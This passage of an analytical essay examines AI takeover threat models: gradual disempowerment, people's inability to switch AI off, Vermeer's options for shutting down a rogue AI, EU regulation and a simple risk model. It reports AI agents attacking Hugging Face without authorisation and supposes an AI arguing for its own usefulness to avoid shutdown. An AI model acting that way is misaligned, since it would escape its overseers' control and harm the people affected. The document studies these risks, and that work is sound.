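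Lee doubts that the doubling has begun. In about 2020 he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company that made them had grown a lot, but the robots had spread much less than he expected, even though they had needed no obvious technical breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars took years to go from handling 99% of situations to being reliable enough for passengers. These examples are good evidence against assuming that a working prototype will soon be common, but weaker evidence about the world Cotra expects, in which AI has already automated most engineering.

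Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening, with 50 years as his middle estimate. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines based on biology. If she is right, people who judge the risk by counting robots could underestimate it.

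### How many people the machines would still need

Well before machines could do without people entirely, they might need only some of them. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough if they wore cameras and earpieces so that an AI could tell them what to do. Lee thinks it would take at least millions, perhaps tens of millions. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the machinery jams, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but people would still be needed in thousands of different places to do the remaining 1%.

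Lee nevertheless thinks a society in which an AI made all the high-level decisions and people did the physical work could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra likewise thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while it still needed people for important physical tasks. AI could therefore take over long before it could cause human extinction and survive it.

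During those years the workers would have some power over the machines, because they could refuse to work. Dutch history also suggests the limits of that power. In September 1944 about 30,000 railway workers went on strike against the German occupation. The Germans brought in their own railway staff to move military trains and blocked food shipments to western cities for several weeks. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter, and the occupation lasted until the German surrender in May 1945. An AI without robots would have no replacement crews of its own, so a general strike might defeat it. But the strikers would need food, water and heating in the meantime, and might depend on the same machines for all three.

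## Handing over control without a fight

Some writers worry less about a machine government that people strike against than about a future in which nobody strikes, because people gave the machines control themselves and still find the arrangement useful. In *The Singularity*, a short essay for the website Edge, Dennett (2015) compared the fear of superintelligence to an urban legend. He thought this fear distracted from a danger that needs no further breakthroughs: people are handing control of civilisation to machines that cannot think.

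### Dennett's clueless machines

Dennett's argument starts from choices that are each sensible on their own. Nobody does long sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong, and a GPS device keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver does. He expected the same to happen in medicine. Once a diagnostic program is provably more reliable than doctors, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. The program then gains authority over treatment, although nobody chose to put it in charge of medicine.

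Dennett saw nothing wrong with relying on machines as long as people remember the machines' limits and keep up their own skills, but he doubted they would do either. Users thought even Eliza, an early conversation program that mostly turned their statements into questions, understood them. Dennett thought people would always be tempted to ask more of such machines than their designers intended. People also lose skills they don't practise, so they may be helpless when the machine stops. He thought the panic could destroy society within days if the internet crashed.

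The Boeing 737 MAX is a good example of giving machines authority "far beyond their competence", as Dennett put it. Its MCAS program pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS was ordinary automation, and a second sensor would have helped far more than a more intelligent program.

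People can also lose the skill to run a system themselves, even if the machine never makes a mistake. Ukraine's blackouts were short because staff could still switch to manual control. If a machine runs the grid perfectly for 30 years, nobody may remember how to operate it by hand.

Both problems can cause terrible disruption, but Dennett's essay doesn't explain why people would leave the machines in charge after the first disasters. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash.

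### Sabien's argument about switching off

Duncan Sabien tries to explain why people might not take control back. In March 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published his argument under his own name. Sabien, in *Takeover Not Required*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People connect AI to anything it can improve, because this makes money or saves lives.
2. Organisations that let the AI act freely overtake those that check its decisions.
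3. Other systems come to rely on it. Switching it off costs more each year, and people cannot agree to pay.
4. The AI eventually becomes a superintelligence whose goals are incompatible with human survival. By then it already runs much of the economy.

For the first step, Sabien cites Google, which used AI in 2016 to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. He writes that companies routinely let models write and run code, often with only nominal supervision, though safety researchers once debated how strictly companies would isolate powerful models.

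He infers that the first system able to threaten humanity will probably be running important infrastructure already, because people give the most work to the best system. This doesn't always follow, since no customer depended on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example. A new model may be more capable than anything on the market for months before anyone outside the laboratory relies on it, and switching it off during those months would cause the least disruption.

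#### The two trading firms

Sabien illustrates the second step with two investment firms that use equally good AI to trade shares. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the AI blindly and can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm earns far more.

Suppose each trade earns $100 on average. The careful firm makes 100 trades a day and the careless one makes 1,000. Over 250 trading days, the careful firm earns $2.5 million and the careless one earns $25 million. Checking pays only if the losses it prevents each year exceed $22.5 million plus the team's salaries.

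Firms can lose out to competitors by being careless as well as by being cautious. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, made many unintended trades and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Investors had to rescue the firm within days, and a competitor later bought it. But carelessness puts a firm at a disadvantage only when its mistakes are large or frequent enough and it bears the losses itself. In the crash of 2010, much of the loss fell on investors who had nothing to do with the programs involved.

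A rule that applied to both firms would also remove the careful firm's disadvantage, just as the five-second pause that ended the fall in the E-mini applied to everyone who traded it. Sabien's example has no regulator, which makes the outcome look more certain than it is. However, a national regulator cannot do much about a careless competitor abroad.

He adds that people could not follow a superintelligence's reasoning. This is a good reason to doubt that a team could approve each decision on its merits, but a weaker objection to crude limits like the five-second pause.

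#### The hospital that cannot go back

For the third step, Sabien imagines a hospital that saves 100 patients a week and then, with AI, saves 200. Removing the AI would restore a situation that everyone recently accepted, but 100 more people would die each week. He calls "just shut it down" a fabricated option. People could physically do it, but he doesn't expect them to agree in time, because there will always be reasonable-sounding experts who think one more improvement is safe.

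The hospital example is a strong argument against removing a system already in use, but a much weaker one against declining to build the next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty based on this difference. It would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications running. The hospital would keep its 200 patients and give up only further improvement. Somebody would still have to judge which applications were safe, ideally before every hospital had one.

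### The lights-out tribute to Edison

According to Sabien, the American government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute when the inventor Thomas Edison died in October 1931. Critics protested that this would waste tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and the plan was reduced to a voluntary dimming of the lights. Sabien argues that a country that would not go without power for two minutes to honour a hero will hardly do so for days because of a threat that many people think is imaginary.

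The president explained the decision a little differently. Hoover (1931), in *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, wrote that people had suggested turning off the current at the generating plants, but he found on inquiry that this would be "a great peril to life" because fire protection, water supply, sanitation, lifts and hospitals all needed electricity. He did not mention two minutes or lost output. Instead he asked everyone to put out their lights for one minute the following evening, and households across the country did so, according to American Heritage's *The Greatest Inventor Dies*.

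Hoover's refusal to interrupt the power is strong evidence that Americans had come to rely heavily on electricity. Edison had opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, and within 50 years the president thought even a momentary interruption would kill someone. But the refusal is poor evidence that people cannot coordinate, because Hoover was declining to risk a life for a ceremony and might have decided differently in an emergency. A great many households did act together at a day's notice, though this took almost no sacrifice.

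Accidental blackouts give a better idea of the harm a deliberate one would cause. Sabien notes that the American blackout of 2003 affected about 50 million people and may have caused as many as 90 deaths. A leader who wanted to cut the power deliberately would have to justify harm on this scale to people who had not yet seen the threat hurt anyone.

The last step of Sabien's argument still depends on superintelligence, and he grants that today's systems are not powerful enough to threaten humanity. Without that step, his argument ends with a society that relies on machines it cannot switch off without serious harm, which is close to what Dennett described. The machines have no aims of their own and would not exploit society's reliance on them.

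### Systems that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tries to take it. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems can't work without their labour and consent. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

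Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Firms make coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because firms need workers. If AI does the work, people lose their main source of income, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

Workers might not notice at first that they are losing economic power. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. AI makes the economy ten times larger, while the workers' share falls to 10%. They now receive 100 units, so they are two-thirds richer than before, although 90% of income goes elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the share then falls to 1%, workers receive 10 units, a sixth of what they started with. Without income from investments or the government, they might then face absolute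 disempowerment, struggling to afford food and land that AI-run firms also want.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A ruler who treats them badly enough risks a revolt, or soldiers who refuse to fire. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less and has less reason to listen to them, as some oil-rich states suggest. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would need them even less.

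**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to keep and spread them. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which limits how harmful a lasting belief can be. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves could preserve a belief even if it harmed people.

A healthy part of society might be able to correct the others. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A country that refused to automate might also fall behind rivals that did. These objections show that the remedies would be harder to carry out, but not that they must fail. The vote still gives some protection to people who pay no tax, including pensioners in many democracies.

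### How capable the AI would have to be

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a plan by the machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts risks by their features, also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the competence involved as "variable".

A handover of control needs far less AI to begin than to complete. Ordinary automation can weaken a particular group's bargaining power, as it has for centuries. Weavers lost theirs to power looms, but society still needed workers. For human labour to stop mattering generally, machines must be able to do nearly everything people do, including the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to offer more competitive alternatives in "almost all societal functions",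 which would require roughly human-level AI throughout the economy.

Under their model of wages, the change could also come late and quickly. In a simplified simulation, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. They then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If this is right, several decades of good news about jobs and pay would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

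AI that could think but not do physical work would not be enough for a takeover, either. It would still need people for work such as repairs, and because those workers could strike, people would keep the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They would lose it only once robots could maintain the machines.

### Whether people would put up with it

The obvious objection is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline assume society stays passive, with many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the process down. Yet technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the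 European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and traditions. He thinks fear of advanced AI might cause a social rupture before the AI arrives.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that decline would be smooth or uniform. But history gives less reason to expect that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites.

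The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is a more hopeful example. After almost five months, the studios accepted limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. But the writers won because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept that people will resist and still argue that resistance weakens as machines improve. The two accounts differ mostly on timing. Jedlička's objection is strong if people organise while their labour is still valuable, but much weaker if rising wages keep them content until shortly before the collapse.

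### Trying to switch off the whole internet

Sabien says the internet could physically be shut down and that the difficulty is getting people to agree. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, suggests that shutting it down would be physically hard too. He asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity.

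One way to shut down the internet is to interfere with routing, the system by which networks tell each other where to send data. The largest networks could all withdraw their routes at once, but many of them are probably outside the United States. Another way is to attack the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the 13 root servers at the top of this system have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers store copies of the information, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

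Vermeer considers it practically impossible to disconnect every cable. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. None of these methods would remove the AI from the computers it had already reached.

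The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion might produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Vermeer also discusses programs that would hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power. He thinks these are more promising, but they are highly speculative and might themselves escape control.

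His conclusion that none of these tools is likely to be reliable supports Sabien, but only for the extreme case. Vermeer assumes a very capable AI that can survive without human maintenance, which no present system can. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better when the targets are known. The targets can be hard to identify. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, an important need was to establish who was responsible. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

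### Systems that people did switch off

On a smaller scale, people have switched off systems they depended on heavily. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to disconnect. Nearly all of the country's routes disappeared within about half an hour, and service stayed off for five days. This was the route withdrawal that Vermeer describes, and it worked because one government had authority over a handful of companies. The government was trying to keep power, which shows that the ability to switch systems off can also be misused.

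Japan temporarily gave up nuclear power, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Over the 14 months after the accident, reactors stopped for maintenance one after another and did not restart, until none was running. Power companies burned more imported gas and oil, and households and firms used less electricity. The government allowed two reactors to restart in July 2012 because it feared summer shortages.

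The United States was among the last countries to ground the 737 MAX, but it then kept the plane grounded for 20 months. Airlines lost a great deal of money and flew other planes.

These cases count against the claim that people never switch off something valuable. But Japan and the airlines had substitutes, and a disaster had already convinced the public. An AI shutdown might lack these advantages. An AI that advised ministers might also argue for its own usefulness, which reactors and aircraft could not do. Japan could close its reactors only because it had other power stations, which suggests that spare capacity matters as much as political will. If every hospital, bank and power company relied on the same few AI models, there might be no substitute available.

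### Whether a handover counts as a takeover

Some definitions of takeover exclude a peaceful handover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI takes part in a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to one. By that standard, nothing described in Dennett's essay or *Gradual Disempowerment* has to count as a takeover.

The case for calling this handover a takeover is that it could be permanent. If machines make the decisions that matter and people cannot regain control, it makes little difference to those people whether anyone intended it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent because even the worst governments in history needed human subjects, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A system that ran without human labour would not depend on people in this way.

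The opposing view is that such an outcome would be a failure of human institutions, because people would have signed every contract, passed every law and ignored every warning. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a small example. From 2015 this government program checked for benefit overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year, which often produced false debts for people with irregular work. It ran until late 2019, and a royal commission later found that officials and ministers had gone ahead despite legal advice against it. The program did nothing to protect itself, so it makes more sense to blame the people who kept it running.

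However, blaming an institution for a loss of control does not settle who has control now. In Australia, ministers kept the power to end the scheme and eventually used it, so there was no takeover. Similarly, a city that cannot pump water without its computers is dangerously dependent on them, but it has not been taken over, because its council still decides what the pumps are for.

Ordinary automation probably cannot go beyond this. A program with fixed rules needs people to repair and update it as circumstances change, and anyone who can update it can also change what it does. Fear of a rival might still stop them from changing it, as with an automatic launch system, but an agreement with that rival could remove that fear.

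The final stage of *Gradual Disempowerment* would be a takeover, even with no hostile aim and no fight, if AI systems set the budgets, wrote the laws and commanded the police, and people could not overrule them. If a small group of owners still directed the machines, it would be a human dictatorship instead. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would keep control for long, because the decisions would be too fast and complex to supervise. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich and powerful and lost ground to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs wanted wealth and influence for themselves. If the machines had no such aims, the owners might stay in charge for as long as they could still instruct them.

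## What the answer means for threat assessment and spending

Governments have had to regulate before anyone knew how intelligent a machine must be to be dangerous. Some of their rules apply to the most capable AI models, regardless of what those models are connected to. Others set security standards for connected products and essential services, whether the attacker is a person or a machine. The European Union has both kinds of rules, which makes it a good place to compare them.

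### Watching capability

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) if they pose what it calls systemic risk. A model counts as posing this risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". These are difficult to measure, so the law presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Ten thousand data-centre chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

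Providers of these models must assess risks, test for dangerous abilities such as writing attack software, meet cybersecurity requirements and report serious incidents to the Commission, according to *Neu*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU left these duties in force when it postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026.

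A company can calculate the computing power a model will need before training begins, but it can test the model's capabilities only once there is a model to test. Computing power is still a rough guide to danger. *Neu* objects that an efficient model below the threshold could develop more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. It also cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than ten times as many, so one threshold now covers models with very different capabilities.

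The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding direct measures of capability. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

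OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies models directly by capability. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, "with the right tools and access", it can find previously unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for Astra, which was then unreleased. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, identifies it as the first model at that level.

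OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections. A model that reaches the Critical threshold can therefore still be released, but only under conditions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

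OpenAI wrote the definition of this threshold and then judged its own model against it, which is an obvious weakness. It published an awkward result, which is some evidence of good faith, though being first to reach a level called Critical is also a form of advertising. The definition also depends partly on infrastructure, but a model with the right skills meets it even when isolated from all other systems. The label therefore doesn't measure how much damage the model could do where it is running.

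### Watching products and services

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets the same duties however intelligent the attacker may be. It covers hardware and software on the EU market whose normal use involves a link to another device or a network, from toys to connected machinery. Manufacturers must:

- assess the security risks and sell the product without known exploitable weaknesses;
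- make the default settings secure, with automatic security updates where these are suitable;
- limit the ways into the product, and protect its essential functions even after an incident;
- keep a list of the main software components inside it;
- fix weaknesses for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years.

These duties apply from 11 December 2027, but a duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller account within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The same timetable applies to severe security incidents, except that the final report is due within a month. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour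 Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

Products that reach the market before December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duty, unless somebody substantially modifies them. This matters a good deal for power stations and waterworks, where a controller may run for decades. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists further exclusions, including software used only through a browser, free open-source software that nobody makes money from, motor vehicles, and medical devices.

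A separate law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, covers organisations that run essential services such as energy, water, transport and health care. They must manage their security risks, report serious incidents quickly, and plan how to maintain and restore service, including through backups. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, they may also have to buy products with stricter security than the Act requires. NIS2 does not specifically require staff to be able to run equipment by hand, although a sensible continuity plan for a power company would include that ability.

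The AI Act has its own rules for AI in critical infrastructure, including human oversight. The July 2026 amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### What each approach would have caught

A capability threshold would not have covered any of the worms, because none of them was a trained AI model. The product rules would have worked better against Slammer, because its victims had failed to install a patch for months and automatic updates would have installed it on some of their machines. But owners can turn automatic updates off, and a company with an important database may well want to test each update first.

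NotPetya got into many companies through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. *Cyber Resilience Act*, in the National Law Review, lists accounting software among the products the EU law covers, and the law requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely. That requirement would have helped only if the program had been on sale in the EU, and even then it might not have stopped a military intelligence service.

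The Act would also have missed much of Shai-Hulud, which spread through packages that programmers often give away. But a company that builds free code into a commercial product must check it and list the main components. It could then quickly find out whether they included an infected package.

A 24-hour warning would have come far too late for Slammer, but it could protect later victims of a worm that spreads over several days. The Act also encourages automatic updates, which adds to the risk of another failure like CrowdStrike's. It requires stricter checks before security software like CrowdStrike's can be sold, which is sensible but doesn't remove the risk.

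A capability threshold would also have missed the grid attacks, since people planned and directed them. Product rules would have helped only a little, because in Ukraine the intruders apparently used genuine logins, and the second Polish plant had a badly configured network, which is the operator's responsibility. NIS2 addresses both problems. It was already EU law when attackers struck Poland in December 2025, though member states had been slow to write it into national law.

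AI agents are the one group of cases where capability rules were aimed at the right companies, but the rules would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents involved ran a research model, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models a company uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level, but a system below that level can evidently do serious harm if people leave logins in public. OpenAI now requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, which partly closes the gap.

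The Cyber Resilience Act would not have covered most of the attack because it generally excludes standalone cloud services, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The firm also says manufacturers must report a weakness when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. Lawyers could dispute whether that term includes an AI agent that nobody told to attack.

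Rules also need people to enforce them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, praised the AI Act as a basis for dealing with AI agents after the summer's incidents, but that the Commission faces criticism for enforcing the Act slowly and giving the task too few resources. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, wants strict rules.

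### A small model of the risk

How much a government should spend on securing infrastructure depends on the attacker it expects. A simple model helps to show why, although all its numbers are illustrative. Write the risk over some period as

R = h × a × f

where

- h is the chance that a hostile system exists;
- a is the chance that it gains access to something important, if it exists;
- f is the chance that people fail to contain it, if it gains access.

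Suppose better security lowers *a* by 0.1 against both a weak attacker and a strong one, and people are less likely to contain the strong one.

| Attacker | h | a | f | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.2, then 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.9, then 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.040 |

The risk from the weak attacker falls by half, a reduction of 0.001, while the risk from the strong attacker falls by only a ninth, a reduction of 0.005. In this example, the same security improvement therefore prevents five times as much expected harm against the strong attacker. The comparison reverses if strong attackers are rare enough. With h at 0.01 for the strong attacker, the reduction is only 0.0005, half that for the weak attacker.

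It is also generous to assume that the same work lowers a by 0.1 in both cases. Suppose a network has n openings, and an attacker has a chance q of getting through any one of them. If the chances are independent, the attacker fails at all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

a = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The next table shows what happens when engineers close five openings out of ten.

| Chance of using one opening (q) | a with ten openings | a with five openings | Fall in a |
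|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Closing half the openings nearly halves the weakest attacker's chance of access but barely changes the strongest attacker's, because five openings are still plenty. In absolute terms, it most reduces the chance of access for the middle attacker, which is good but not superb. The AI agents of 2026 are probably near that level, so security work looks especially valuable at present. The model is too favorable to defenders in one respect, because the agents combined small openings that would have been useless separately.

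This partly explains why people who agree about computer security disagree about its value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect even a massive effort to make little difference against a superintelligence, which corresponds to the bottom row or something worse. In that case it is better to spend on lowering h, by monitoring laboratories and stopping them from building such a system. Someone who expects human-level copies or criminals with good software should spend much more on the openings. Both should find it useful to monitor capability, which gives some idea of how fast q is rising.

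In the peaceful handover that Sabien describes, people give the machine access themselves, so a is 1 from the start. Closing openings then has no effect, which leaves only f.

### Measures that hold up against a clever attacker

Manual fallback lowers f, so it reduces the risk however the attacker got in. In the first table, halving f for the strong attacker would cut the risk from 0.045 to about 0.023, a much larger reduction than the security improvement achieved. A more intelligent attacker would find it no easier to remotely defeat a breaker that an engineer closes by hand.

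A strong attacker could still defeat fallback by striking more sites than there are crews, or by persuading staff that nothing was wrong. Fallback also works only if people are willing to use it. Against a gradual handover, its main benefit is to make switching off the automated systems tolerable, which gives politicians one less reason to delay.

Isolation works very well when it is complete. In the model, closing the last opening cuts even the strongest attacker's chance of access from 0.5 to zero. But complete isolation is hard to achieve, as the removable drives at Natanz and the package service at OpenAI showed. Isolation also makes security updates harder to install, so an isolated system may have many old weaknesses when something does get in. Isolation suits machinery that rarely changes, such as a chemical plant's safety system, better than it suits an office.

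Limited permissions reduce the harm that follows from access, and they cost less than keeping spare crews. They stop an ordinary program completely. They are weaker against capable agents when software enforces them, because the software may have flaws that let an agent obtain more permissions. A physical limit, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a safe point, avoids this problem because it works no matter who controls the valve.

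The important difference between these measures is whether they rely on the attacker overlooking something. Keeping settings secret or weaknesses unpublished protects only against attackers who fail to find them. Physical disconnection, mechanical stops and trained staff do not rely on the attacker's ignorance, but they cost money every year, and a finance minister will see no return in a decade without serious attacks.

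### Whether fear of smart machines distracts from dumb ones

Some computer scientists think the public worries about the wrong machines. Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argues that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reasons as follows:

1. Intelligence is not a single scale that machines are climbing. An AI system may be superb in one narrow area and useless elsewhere. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not even move the pieces.
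2. People see the narrow skill and assume general competence, so they use the system where it doesn't work.
3. The resulting mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash, threaten individuals but not humanity.
4. Worry about superhuman intelligence, which is a very remote threat, hides this real one.

He wants designers to build systems that recognise the limits of their competence and warn users who go beyond them. That would have been good advice in several of the failures of earlier decades, and following it doesn't require a view about superintelligence.

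The first step no longer holds up well. Bundy's examples end in 2016, and he doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive soon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face sometimes acted foolishly, but they were not narrow in the way that Deep Blue was. The second step still looks just as sound, because people are tempted to trust machines further as the machines become more impressive.

Bundy also makes an exception to his third step. A dumb machine could threaten humanity, he writes, if people were stupid enough to let it release weapons of mass destruction. He thinks the United States came close to doing this with the Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983. Satellites would have detected Soviet missiles and lasers would have destroyed them within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve the launch of the lasers. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the system would most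 likely raise a false alarm and start the war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for attacks. He recalls British defence scientists admitting that they agreed. Bundy claims the campaign succeeded. This probably gives the critics too much credit, since the programme also had technical and financial troubles, but the campaign is a good example of the benefits of paying attention to dumb machines.

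*Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint about distraction in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that people should generally assume such claims about distraction are false. On this view, the dangers have common causes, such as haste and excessive trust, and therefore common remedies. For example, OpenAI designed its safeguards for Astra both to stop malicious users and to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions, according to Axios. Limiting an account's permissions likewise protects against a worm, a thief and an AI agent.

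#### The survey experiments

Researchers can test whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

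One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be, though the questions varied across experiments.

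The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. Regardless of what they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

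In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop, so chance is a reasonable explanation, but a small effect remains possible.

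These are good experiments, but they address a narrower question than Bundy's. They measured opinions right after a few minutes of reading, while he was worried about years of public debate. The present harms they covered included bias, misinformation and lost jobs, but not a failing power grid or an automatic weapon. They also measured ordinary people's concern rather than how a ministry sets its budget.

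Extinction warnings may not mobilise many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They report that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, people who want tighter control of advanced AI might win more support by talking about ordinary failures.

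People can worry about two risks at once, but the same euro cannot pay for both a water company's repair crew and an AI laboratory's safety testers. The reply to Bundy is therefore most convincing for measures that work against both dumb and smart machines, such as limited permissions. It is less convincing for a compute threshold, which does nothing about worms, or for replacing old controllers at a waterworks, which will not make the next AI model easier to control.
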